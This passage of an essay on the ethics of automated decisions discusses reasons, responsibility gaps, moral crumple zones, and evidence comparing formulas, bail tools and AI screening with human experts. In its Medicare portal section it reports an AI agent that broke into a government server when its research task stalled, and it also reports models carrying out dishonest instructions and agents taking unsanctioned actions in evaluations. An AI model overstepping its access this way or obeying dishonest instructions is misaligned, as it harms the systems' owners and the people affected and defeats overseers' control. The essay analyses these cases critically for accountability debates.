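*What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, uses the case of Catherine Taylor of Arkansas to show what it is like to get a decision without reasons. The Red Cross turned her down for a job after an automated background check attributed to her a drug charge that belonged to another Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. The screening company had enough information to tell the two women apart, including the applicant's address and Social Security number, but its "instant" product did not use it. She later found at least ten other companies with false reports about her.

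Carmen Arroyo had even less information than Taylor, who at least knew which accusation she had to disprove. In 2015 an accident left Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. A screening product called CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record but gave no details. No court had ever convicted Mikhail of a crime. The building's manager refused him without knowing what he was supposed to have done.

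Rubel and colleagues argue that both families suffered an informational wrong on top of the lost job and the lost home. People need information to act effectively, for example by contesting a report, and to understand their own situation and decide what to think about it. The second need remains even when the decision is correct and nothing can change it. If the bank was right to refuse Anna, she may still want to know whether to try again after the summer or give up on the van.

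Having a human decision-maker was no protection in the Arroyo case, because the manager had no reasons to give. Human institutions also routinely withhold reasons. Huq gives the example of American judges who decline to hear an appeal without explaining why. A bank's software, meanwhile, could print the main reasons on every refusal letter. Better explanation would remove much of this wrong, whether or not a person was involved in the decision.

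The explanation "two missed repayments" tells Anna what counted against her, but a hearing must also give her a chance to answer it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that some call Article 22 the "Kafka provision" and suggests that a bank could let customers phone to have a person reconsider an automatic refusal. That would give Anna a hearing as long as the person on the phone is allowed to take the hospital into account.

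Huq doubts that such hearings are of much use in general. When the law fixes in advance which facts count, the person has nothing useful to add, so someone two months short of the pension age cannot get a pension by arguing for it. Huq also expects wealth, education and class to predict who appeals. The first objection does not apply to Anna's case, because the missing fact plainly bears on whether she will repay. The unequal use of appeals is a reason for the bank to ask every applicant about unusual circumstances before it decides.

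A hearing does not obviously need a human listener. If a language model read Anna's letter and could change the result, she would have been heard in every practical sense, though she might still feel that nobody had listened.

### Who bears the weight?

Susienka's main argument is about that feeling. She borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of "recognition respect", the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents, unlike admiration, which they have to earn. When a court sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks that somebody must "bear the moral weight". This means endorsing the judgement for this particular person, in full awareness of what it will do to their life. A system may reach the same result as the experts without anyone bearing that weight, and an official who only reports its output does not bear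 it either.

Explanation cannot remedy this wrong, because the person lacks recognition, not information. An appeal can partly remedy it, since a reviewer who takes the case seriously provides that recognition, though late. But someone who accepts a correct refusal without appealing never receives it.

Susienka's argument also applies to a good deal of bureaucracy that involves no computer. A clerk who adds up points on a form and posts the refusal does not bear the weight of the decision, and Susienka accepts that a community can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it.

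A prisoner may not care whether the judge lost sleep over the case, so why should anyone want this? Part of Susienka's answer, which draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, is that people who have to confront what the law does in particular cases keep asking whether the law is right. That is plausible, but it describes a benefit to the public and doesn't show that the judge owes this confrontation to the prisoner.

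Suppose a widow learns that a program wrote a close friend's letter of condolence, and that the friend sent it without reading it. The friend has let her down, even if every word was right. That would still be true if she never found out, so the wrong is not that her feelings were hurt.

The comparison works because friends owe each other attention. Susienka likewise focuses on relationships that already carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient, judge and defendant, or fellow citizens. A bank owes Anna honesty and fair terms, but it is much less clear that it owes her this kind of attention. Susienka expects the decisions that need protection to concern liberty, health and relationships. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), which also starts from dignity, goes much further and calls for a genuine human in the loop for all consequential decisions about people's rights and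 well-being, including credit approval. Extending the recognition argument to credit would require some further reason to think that lenders owe borrowers more than a fair answer.

Susienka, like Pianca, thinks that machines cannot give recognition because they lack the consciousness it requires. She adds that even if a machine could, people might still be wrong to hand over duties that they owe to one another. This second claim would hold however advanced AI became.

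Susienka also argues that people who hand over such decisions degrade their own dignity. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey's idea that people flourish by taking "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who spent ten years reading out sentences chosen by a system might well lose the ability to decide on one herself. This is a testable prediction about habits, and it gives the prisoner no separate grounds for complaint.

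### When a machine spares people an indignity

Contrary to the assumption so far, Huq thinks facing a machine may often be more respectful than facing a person, especially in welfare offices and criminal courts that process people in bulk. An applicant may have to lay out their failings before a powerful stranger, possibly with others listening. The stranger ranks them in a few minutes and may simply dislike them. Someone applying for benefits after a divorce might much prefer to fill in a form at home and get an answer from a machine that forms no opinion of them.

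Susienka concedes that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer a machine's decision, and she does not want to prevent them from having one. Her position fits a right to opt out of machine decisions better than a ban on them.

### From a wrong to a right

Even if a machine's decision can wrong someone, a right to a human decision needs its own justification. A talk listed on OxTalks, Oxford University's events site, considers three possible grounds: dignity, the wish for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons, and democratic values. The speaker concludes that justifying the right is "surprisingly involved", though not impossible, and that the right may entail more than people expect. For example, if denying someone recognition violates a right, then everyone whose form the clerk processed with the points table has a claim too.

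Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is harsher and concludes that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, including dignity. He would replace a general right to a human in the loop with several ways of involving people before, after and above the loop. Some of the wrongs described here call for that approach, since limits on data belong before the decision and a hearing can come after it. But recognition has to come from someone who considers the particular case, so people who set good rules for the system cannot provide it in advance.

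Susienka defends a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants public deliberation to settle which ones. Public opinion is therefore relevant.

### What attitudes can and cannot show

Susienka cites a 2021 poll by IE University in Spain in which more than half of Europeans supported replacing some of their legislators with AI. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everyone finds rule by machines degrading, though a person could support replacing legislators without wanting to be sentenced by software. Susienka suspects that mistrust between people explains such answers, and would rather rebuild trust than expand the use of AI.

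The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also suggests that the public, which now prefers human decisions, may in time call for AI to make government decisions. Huq similarly expects that what seems dehumanising today may seem sensible to the next generation, and suspects that the demand for human review is little more than an aesthetic preference. But a change in attitudes would not settle whether being judged by a machine violates dignity, because people could stop objecting either when they realise it was never an insult or when they get used to being insulted.

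Some evidence suggests that people care about how officials treat them as well as about the result. Research associated with the American psychologist Tom Tyler links the chance to be heard by an official with greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, although other researchers have recently challenged this. If the link holds, governments have a practical reason to offer hearings. But greater willingness to obey would not show that the hearings were real, since a polite chatbot with no power to change anything might have the same effect.

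People may dislike a machine judge because they expect it to make more mistakes, which is a worry about accuracy rather than dignity. To measure concern about dignity, researchers have to tell survey respondents that a human judge and a machine are right equally often and give the same reasons, then ask whether they still object to the machine.

Even then, the answers would not show whether anyone had suffered a wrong. A patient who feels insulted because the surgeon is a woman has no legitimate complaint. Another tenant whom CrimSAFE screened out might not mind and look for a different apartment, but the manager would still owe that tenant a reason. Attitudes are better evidence about which kind of right would suit people. If some applicants want to explain themselves to a person and others dread it, a bank that lets them choose can respect both groups, while a ban on automated loan decisions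 would force the second group into an interview.

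## Who is responsible for a decision that a machine has made?

The manager who turned Mikhail Arroyo away and the company behind CrimSAFE could blame each other, but it isn't hard to fault both, because the manager could have asked for details of the alleged record and the company could have supplied them. Philosophers worry more about cases in which a machine causes harm even though everyone who built and used it took reasonable care. They call this a responsibility gap, because someone seems answerable for the harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

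### No knowledge, no control, no blame

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with how people assign blame for ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manufacturer specified, the operator is responsible for any harm it does, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns down their own house with a normal candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the company that made it is. The operating manual matters because it tells users what the machine will do, and so gives them control over it.

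Matthias argues that engineers have gradually given up this control. They can read and correct the rules in an old-fashioned expert system. A neural network has only numerical weights, so they have to test it and infer what it has learned. A system that uses reinforcement learning keeps adjusting itself by trial and error while in use, which makes some mistakes unavoidable. Software agents also act where their makers can't see them, and the makers may not hear of a fault until much later.

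In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The argument has three steps:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
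2. Once a machine learns for itself, neither its makers nor its users can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. So none of them is to blame for the harm it does in that case.

Matthias doesn't think people can avoid the problem by giving up learning machines, because tasks such as traffic control are too complex for simpler programs. That may be true of traffic control, but banks lent money for centuries without machine learning, so a bank that wanted to avoid the problem could go back to having loan officers make the decisions.

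The second premise is true of particular cases but not of the general pattern. Under the looser of the two cut-offs described earlier, Anna's bank wrongly refuses about 45 applicants in every 1,000. The managers can't know that Anna will be one of them, but they know roughly how many there will be, and they chose that number over the alternatives. Matthias rejects this reply, arguing that a statistic about lifts in general guarantees nothing about any one lift. But blame doesn't require a guarantee. Someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge is to blame for hitting a car even though they couldn't have known which one they would hit.

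In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine is responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and the officer did not choose this one. Sparrow also rejects blaming the machine, which Matthias had said little about, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

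Matthias asks society to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap, while Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths. Sparrow's conclusion seems too strong for less serious decisions. Few people would give up lifts that learn from experience just because nobody is to blame when one makes a passenger miss a meeting.

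### Four gaps instead of one

Blame is only part of what people want when something goes wrong. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

The culpability gap is the one Matthias described, in which nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own conduct to those it affects. If Anna asks the officer why the bank refused her and the officer doesn't know, she faces this gap even if somebody at the bank is plainly to blame. The public accountability gap is its counterpart in government, where citizens and parliaments cannot get an agency to explain what it has done. The active responsibility gap arises before any harm occurs, when people who build or use a system don't realise that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the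 means or motivation to do it.

Dealing with one of the four can leave another unresolved. A welfare office might publish a full account of its model and still have nobody to blame for a wrong refusal. Or a court might fine a bank director over the bank's refusal of Anna, which formally deals with culpability, while she still gets no explanation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the distinction to criticise three common reactions: treating the gap as new and insoluble, dismissing it as a false problem, and expecting a single legal or technical tool to close it. They propose designing systems so that outcomes can be traced to people who understand them, which is part of the wider question of what makes human control real.

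### Did somebody accept the risk?

Daniel Tigard, who dismisses the gap, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including demanding an explanation and requiring them to put things right. When one of these practices is ruled out, others may still be possible. A bank that could not have foreseen that Anna would be refused can still owe her an explanation and a review of the decision.

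Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur. If a company knows that its system will sometimes cause harm and uses it anyway, it seems to have accepted responsibility for that harm. If it ought to have known and didn't check, it was negligent. A gap could then occur only if the risk was impossible to foresee or reasonable to take.

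Responsibility is hard to assign when a machine causes harm through a risk that was reasonable to take. Suppose a bank's loan officers wrongly refuse 100 people in a year, 20 of them because an officer was careless. The bank replaces the officers with a well-tested model that wrongly refuses 60 people a year, all through errors that no reasonable test would have caught. Applicants as a group are better off, but none of those 60 people can blame anyone for the mistake, as the 20 refused by careless officers could.

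People already suffer plenty of harm that is nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The machine's refusals feel different from the sandstorm because they look like decisions, and people are used to having someone to blame for a bad decision. That expectation may be out of date. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) similarly attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology.

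Königs also asks why a gap would matter if it existed. One answer is that companies that escape blame will take less care. But the law can also deter carelessness by fining a company, or making it pay for any harm its system causes, without finding anyone morally at fault. Anna's 60 fellow applicants may care more about compensation than about finding someone to blame.

Others may want an apology, and institutions can give one even when the strict rules of blame don't require it. Nyholm and Lang, writing about medical AI whose workings doctors cannot inspect, accept that there are gaps in responsibility and propose that the people involved voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A driver who hits a child through no fault of their own usually visits the family, and most people would think less of a driver who didn't. The proposal's weakness is that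 it depends on people accepting responsibility when they could stay silent, and companies have lawyers who advise silence.

### Could a gap be welcome?

John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some responsibility gaps are worth having. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients who need it must deny it to one of them. Whoever chooses may feel guilty for years, and the family of the patient who goes without may blame them. If a machine chooses, nobody has to bear that guilt and blame, or at least not as much of it.

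Danaher does not recommend this for every decision. The doctor would benefit, but it is less clear whether the families would. In Susienka's view, the patient who loses the ventilator is owed a person who bears the moral weight of that decision, but the machine would relieve the doctor of that weight. Danaher had also warned in earlier work that people who hand over their decisions may end up merely approving what a machine recommends and gradually stop acting as moral agents.

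Someone still has to decide how the machine should choose between patients, for example by age or chance of survival. That person makes the tragic choice in advance for thousands of patients, without meeting any of them. Delegation makes the guilt easier to bear mainly by distancing the person who chooses from the people affected, but that distance also makes it easier to choose badly.

### Blame for whoever is nearest

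An institution under pressure to name a culprit may blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which is designed to collapse in a crash so that the driver survives.

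One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Because the autopilot usually flew the plane at that height, they had little of the practice they needed when they had to take over in an emergency.

The officer in Anna's third arrangement, who clicks to release the letters, is in a similar position. If the bank expects 400 letters in an eight-hour day, the officer has 72 seconds for each, and the file contains nothing about a hospital. When a newspaper reports Anna's story, the bank can truthfully say that a human approved the refusal.

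The shortage of blame that worries Matthias can lead to the misplaced blame that worries Elish, because people dislike a harm with no culprit and the employee whose name is on the file is the easiest person to find. Like Elish, Matthias wanted to avoid the injustice of blaming people for machines they could not control. A law that demands human approval can make this injustice more common if it doesn't also give the person approving the time, information and authority to refuse.

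### Does delegation make people less honest?

An experiment suggests that people find it useful not to know what a machine will do, although all these arguments treat that ignorance as an unfortunate side effect of the technology. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) gave people a standard test of honesty in which participants report the result of a die roll and earn more money for a higher number. Participants can therefore earn more by lying, for example by reporting a six after rolling a two.

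Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine and instructed it in one of three ways:

- **Rules.** The participant stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- **Training data.** The participant chose which set of past reports the machine should learn from, and the sets ranged from honest to dishonest.
- **Goals.** The participant set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

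About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. This fell to about 75 per cent when they gave a machine rules for reporting, and fell further when they chose its training data. When they set the machine a goal, only 12 to 16 per cent stayed honest. To cheat with rules, a participant has to write "if I roll a two, report a six", which is clearly an instruction to lie. Turning a dial towards profit has much the same effect, but the participant doesn't have to write the lie down.

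The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a large language model. People did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from the human agents, but the models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often. Explicit prohibitions on cheating reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. Human subordinates who object to dishonest instructions are a safeguard, and an employer may not notice this until a machine has replaced them.

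The participant who turns the dial to profit knows roughly what will follow, controls it and keeps the money. The usual conditions for blame are met, so none of this demonstrates a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The experiment does give a reason to be suspicious when people plead ignorance. If vague instructions make cheating more comfortable, a manager has a motive to keep them vague, and is then partly responsible for not knowing what the system did. A bank manager who would never write "refuse people who have been ill" might readily set a model to minimise defaults and ask no further questions.

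The experiment also gives some support to the idea of an active responsibility gap, since people who delegated took less care to behave well. But the stakes were small, and the money came from a research budget. A manager who sees angry customers every week may behave better than someone who will never meet the person harmed by the lie. The experiment can't show whether participants felt less guilty or had persuaded themselves that "maximise profit" was a legitimate request.

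### Making the machine a legal person

If no human can be held responsible, a legislature could make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause.

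The idea of an electronic person has a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose a lawsuit, though nobody thinks it has feelings. An electronic person could in principle hold a fund and pay victims from it, so victims would not have to prove which engineer made which mistake.

More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics protested against the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They thought it overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do, and they rejected the comparison with companies because people represent and direct a company. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use the new status to escape liability. If a manufacturer put €50,000 into a robot's fund and the robot caused €2 million of damage, the fund would run out and the manufacturer would owe nothing more. Compulsory insurance would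 pay victims just as quickly and leave the manufacturer liable for any damage it didn't cover. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject on 30 October 2026 in a speech to AI experts at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and objected to giving them rights or legal personality. In the English wording that Arab News reported, he said that doing so risks obscuring human responsibility and "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity".

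Large companies can be faceless too, as Catherine Taylor found when she tried to correct her record. But a court can summon a company's directors, and a journalist can ask them why they acted as they did. If the law held only the machine responsible, a victim might receive money and still have nobody to question. The Pope's objection applies most directly to the moral and public accountability gaps. It is weaker against a scheme that used a robot's fund only to pay victims and left everyone else's liability unchanged, although it is hard to see what personhood would then add to insurance.

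### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 tested these positions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was training and evaluating an experimental model as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by using tools such as a web browser. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

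The agent ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. Unlike in Anna's case, no one was refused anything, but the agent still caused a small harm that no human chose.

OpenAI said it had not intended the activity. Much of the commentary went further and attributed the act to the machine. *Hostile acts without intent*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, described the model as hacking "of its own volition". By Matthias's argument, it would be hard to hold anyone at OpenAI responsible, because nobody there knew that the agent would attack this portal or directed it to do so.

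But people had made the choices that allowed it to happen. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports, citing the company's statement, that the model was for internal use only and that OpenAI ran it without the full set of safeguards in its public products. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that Australia should prosecute the company, which could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Dana McKay of RMIT University called it disingenuous to describe the behaviour as "misaligned", because these models are built to overcome obstacles. This argument from accepted risk fits the facts better than the claim that nobody was in control.

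The amount of blame depends on what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen in June, and some of the best-known evidence came later. OpenAI's agents attacked other platforms during testing in July. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. A developer who connects a similar agent to the internet today can hardly claim that such actions were unforeseeable. It is less clear whether OpenAI could have claimed this in June, though a company that strips safeguards from a capable model has some reason to watch it closely.

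Nobody was watching the agent closely enough to catch the breach promptly. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, dates the breach to 18 June and notes that OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August. OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. Matthias had predicted that an agent's maker might learn of a fault only much later. That may excuse part of the first delay but none of the second, since the agent played no part in it and OpenAI by then had both the knowledge and the control that blame requires.

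OpenAI's notice was poor. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The email said OpenAI's review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but later that month the company said the model had. For a while, there was a moral accountability gap on this point because OpenAI was willing to explain what its agent had done, but its explanation was wrong.

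Public accountability has been uneven. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), much as Nyholm and Lang would want, and said it intended to "take accountability". The Australian parliament obtained nearly 100 pages of correspondence. But the government published only the recommendations of its own review and withheld the findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell the authorities, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

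No person approved the agent's steps, so there was no operator to serve as a crumple zone. The staff who checked the inbox had even less control over the agent than OpenAI did, yet people could easily have blamed them for the lost day and a half.

Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, said that an agent has no legal personality and so can't have the intent or knowledge required for an offence such as unauthorised access to data. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the company or a person in it, which Hattie expected to be very difficult when the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Making the agent a legal person would hardly help, because a conviction would punish nobody. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the breach broke no current law, although Hattie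 could not say whether anyone had committed an offence. The police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, explains that the offence could make it a crime to develop a model that carries out harmful acts if the developer did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The trial would be about what OpenAI did before it ran the agent: which safeguards it removed, whether the task needed open internet access, and who was meant to be watching. A prosecutor would not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the agent to enter the portal or knew that it would. A developer that had taken every reasonable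 step would be innocent even if its agent broke in somewhere, and the government would have to decide whether to make it pay for the damage anyway.

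## Can it be wrong to insist on a human decision?

A law that punishes developers for the harm their machines do gives institutions a reason to leave decisions with people. But people also cause harm, sometimes more than machines do. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes and went back to letting people choose where to dig. Huq notes that people found defective pipes at a far lower rate, so crews wasted digs while bad pipes stayed in the ground elsewhere.

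The case for delegating decisions is that such harms are common and hard to see. Catherine Taylor could tell a reporter what a machine had done to her, but families whose pipes the tool would have found cannot do the same, because nobody knows who they are.

### Formulas against experts

The evidence predates machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which Huq calls a classic treatment, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, someone enters a few facts into a formula and accepts the result. Meehl predicted that the formula would do better. Huq also cites a 2005 meta-analysis on sex offenders, which found that statistical formulas were the most accurate way available to predict who would reoffend.

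One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer to the same file every time. A loan officer might lend Anna the money after reading her file on Monday but refuse if he read the same file on Friday, and at least one of those decisions would be a mistake.

A formula can go wrong when it lacks a relevant fact. Researchers call such facts "broken legs", after the example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema but doesn't take into account that he has just broken his leg. Anna's hospital stay is another example. An expert who overruled the formula only in such cases would be more accurate than the formula, but experts tend to find too many such exceptions. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made a risk tool less accurate by overriding it.

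Experts also disagree with each other. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal judges no longer had to follow the national sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. According to one study Huq cites, differences between judges' sentences then doubled, and a defendant who happened to get a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased.

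Sentencing guidelines can eliminate disparity and still be wrong, for example by giving everyone five years too many. Huq grants that nobody can call a disparity unjustified without some idea of what punishment is for. Still, it is hard to think of a theory of punishment in which the right sentence depends on which judge hears the case.

### Bail, and the people nobody could observe

Bail decisions became the best-known modern test of formulas against judges. A judge has to predict whether a defendant, if released, will come back for trial and stay out of trouble. Huq cites work by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues as evidence that machines can jail fewer people needlessly than judges do, and also release fewer who go on to offend. Huq also cites a study of domestic violence cases by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes, which found that machine-led decisions could have cut the share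 of repeat offenders among those released from 20 per cent to 10.

These comparisons are all limited because researchers can observe only what released defendants do. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, and judges release 100 of them and jail the rest. Ten of those released commit another offence, so a model trained on them estimates the risk for all 200 at 10 per cent. But the judges may have jailed the others for something not in the record, such as a threat made in the courtroom. If 40 of those jailed would have offended, the true risk for the whole group was 25 per cent, and courts following the model would have released dangerous people even though it appeared accurate.

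Researchers can partly solve this problem where courts assign cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, and researchers can use their behaviour to estimate what the strict judge's prisoners might have done if released. This method doesn't work for defendants whom every judge jails.

Huq cites a more fundamental criticism from 2019, a statement whose signatories doubted that anyone can predict violence by a particular individual, partly because no good measure of a tendency to violence exists. Such tools are also mathematically hard to make fair, because equalising one common measure of wrongful "high risk" labels between groups generally makes another unequal. Huq replies that going back to judges wouldn't solve this, because judges can spread their errors just as unevenly while making more of them. That is a good reply if judges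 do make more errors, but the missing outcomes make this hard to establish for bail.

### Breast screening with fewer radiologists

Medicine can offer better evidence, because a cancer that doctors miss is usually found later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

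Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The main measure was cancers diagnosed between screenings after a scan had missed them, of which there were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12 per cent difference could be due to chance, but the results did show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, which was the researchers' aim.

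The raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* make the benefit look less simple. Screening with AI found 338 cancers, and another 82 appeared later; without AI, the numbers were 262 and 93. AI therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two random groups of this size should have about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra ones probably would have surfaced after the two-year follow-up or never caused trouble. Early detection may save a woman's life if her tumour would have surfaced later, but otherwise she is treated for nothing.

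The trial delegated fairly little to the machine. A radiologist read every scan, and the machine decided whether a second would too. Insisting on a second radiologist for every scan would have used scarce specialist time and, on these figures, caught no more cancers. The trial can't show what would happen without the first radiologist.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system's own readings with those of human readers in 115,973 cases. For every 10,000 women, the system found about 18 more cancers than the first human reader and recalled about 100 more women for tests. People would disagree about whether that trade-off is acceptable. But if such results hold up in ordinary clinics, requiring a radiologist on every scan will need a justification other than finding cancers, perhaps catching rare failures that testers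 didn't anticipate.

### Prescriptions with a shrinking check

Utah has delegated more, for a much less dangerous condition. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions written by an AI system. Patients scan their faces with an app and enter their medical history, and the system scores the acne, picks one of eight creams or gels and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), physicians withdraw in stages:

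| Patients | What the physician does | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Reviews each prescription before it goes out | Recommends |
| Next 400 | Reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out | Decides, subject to later correction |
| All later patients | Checks at least 10 per cent, once a month | Decides, usually with no human review |

By the third stage, most patients receive a solely automated decision. No person writes the prescriptions, but each one still carries a clinician's name, and that clinician could easily become the crumple zone that Elish describes.

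A hundred patients may be too few to reveal a rare error. If the system mistook something serious for acne in one patient out of 200, there would be a 61 per cent chance of no such case among the first 100 patients, and an 8 per cent chance of none among the first 500. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's medical adviser says it also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resemble Utah's patients. HealthDay reports that two other health pilots in the state need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. That seems a sensible condition for any such scheme, since the number of patients treated doesn't show how well they did.

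The argument for the pilot depends on what care patients would otherwise get. A visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, pointed to high prices, long waits and a shortage of health workers. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects that a machine practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as a doctor, and doubts that it can. Whyte may be right, but requiring a doctor might still leave some patients worse off, because they would get no treatment.

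The pilot is unlikely to settle the matter. The company sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, but these can't show how the same patients would have done with a dermatologist or with no care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for twelve months without endorsing the company's use of AI.

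### Why Huq rejects a general right

If machines sometimes make better decisions than people, a right to a human decision needs a justification strong enough to outweigh the loss in decision quality. Huq examines four possible justifications (accuracy, participation and reasons, individual treatment, and wider harms to society) and finds that none supports a general right.

Huq points out that American law has never promised anyone a correct decision. Courts that convict "beyond reasonable doubt" accept that they will occasionally convict an innocent person. People can claim a right to a system with an acceptable error rate, which favours machines where they make fewer mistakes. On this view, Catherine Taylor would have to show that the system that misidentified her was inadequate, and the mistake alone would not prove that. She would still have a strong case, because the screening company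 ignored information it already held.

People may also want to take part in a decision for its own sake. Huq answers that even American criminal defendants mostly take part through a lawyer, and that those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep the judge at a distance. Others may hope that a human will show them mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. That is a fair answer to someone who claims a legal right, but a weaker one to Francis, because a society can have good reason to keep a place for mercy even if no individual is entitled to it.

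Huq discusses the demand for individual treatment using an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue now and is probably right. A friend who walks past and sees it believes the same thing. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would not, so only the friend's belief depends on the screen's actual color.

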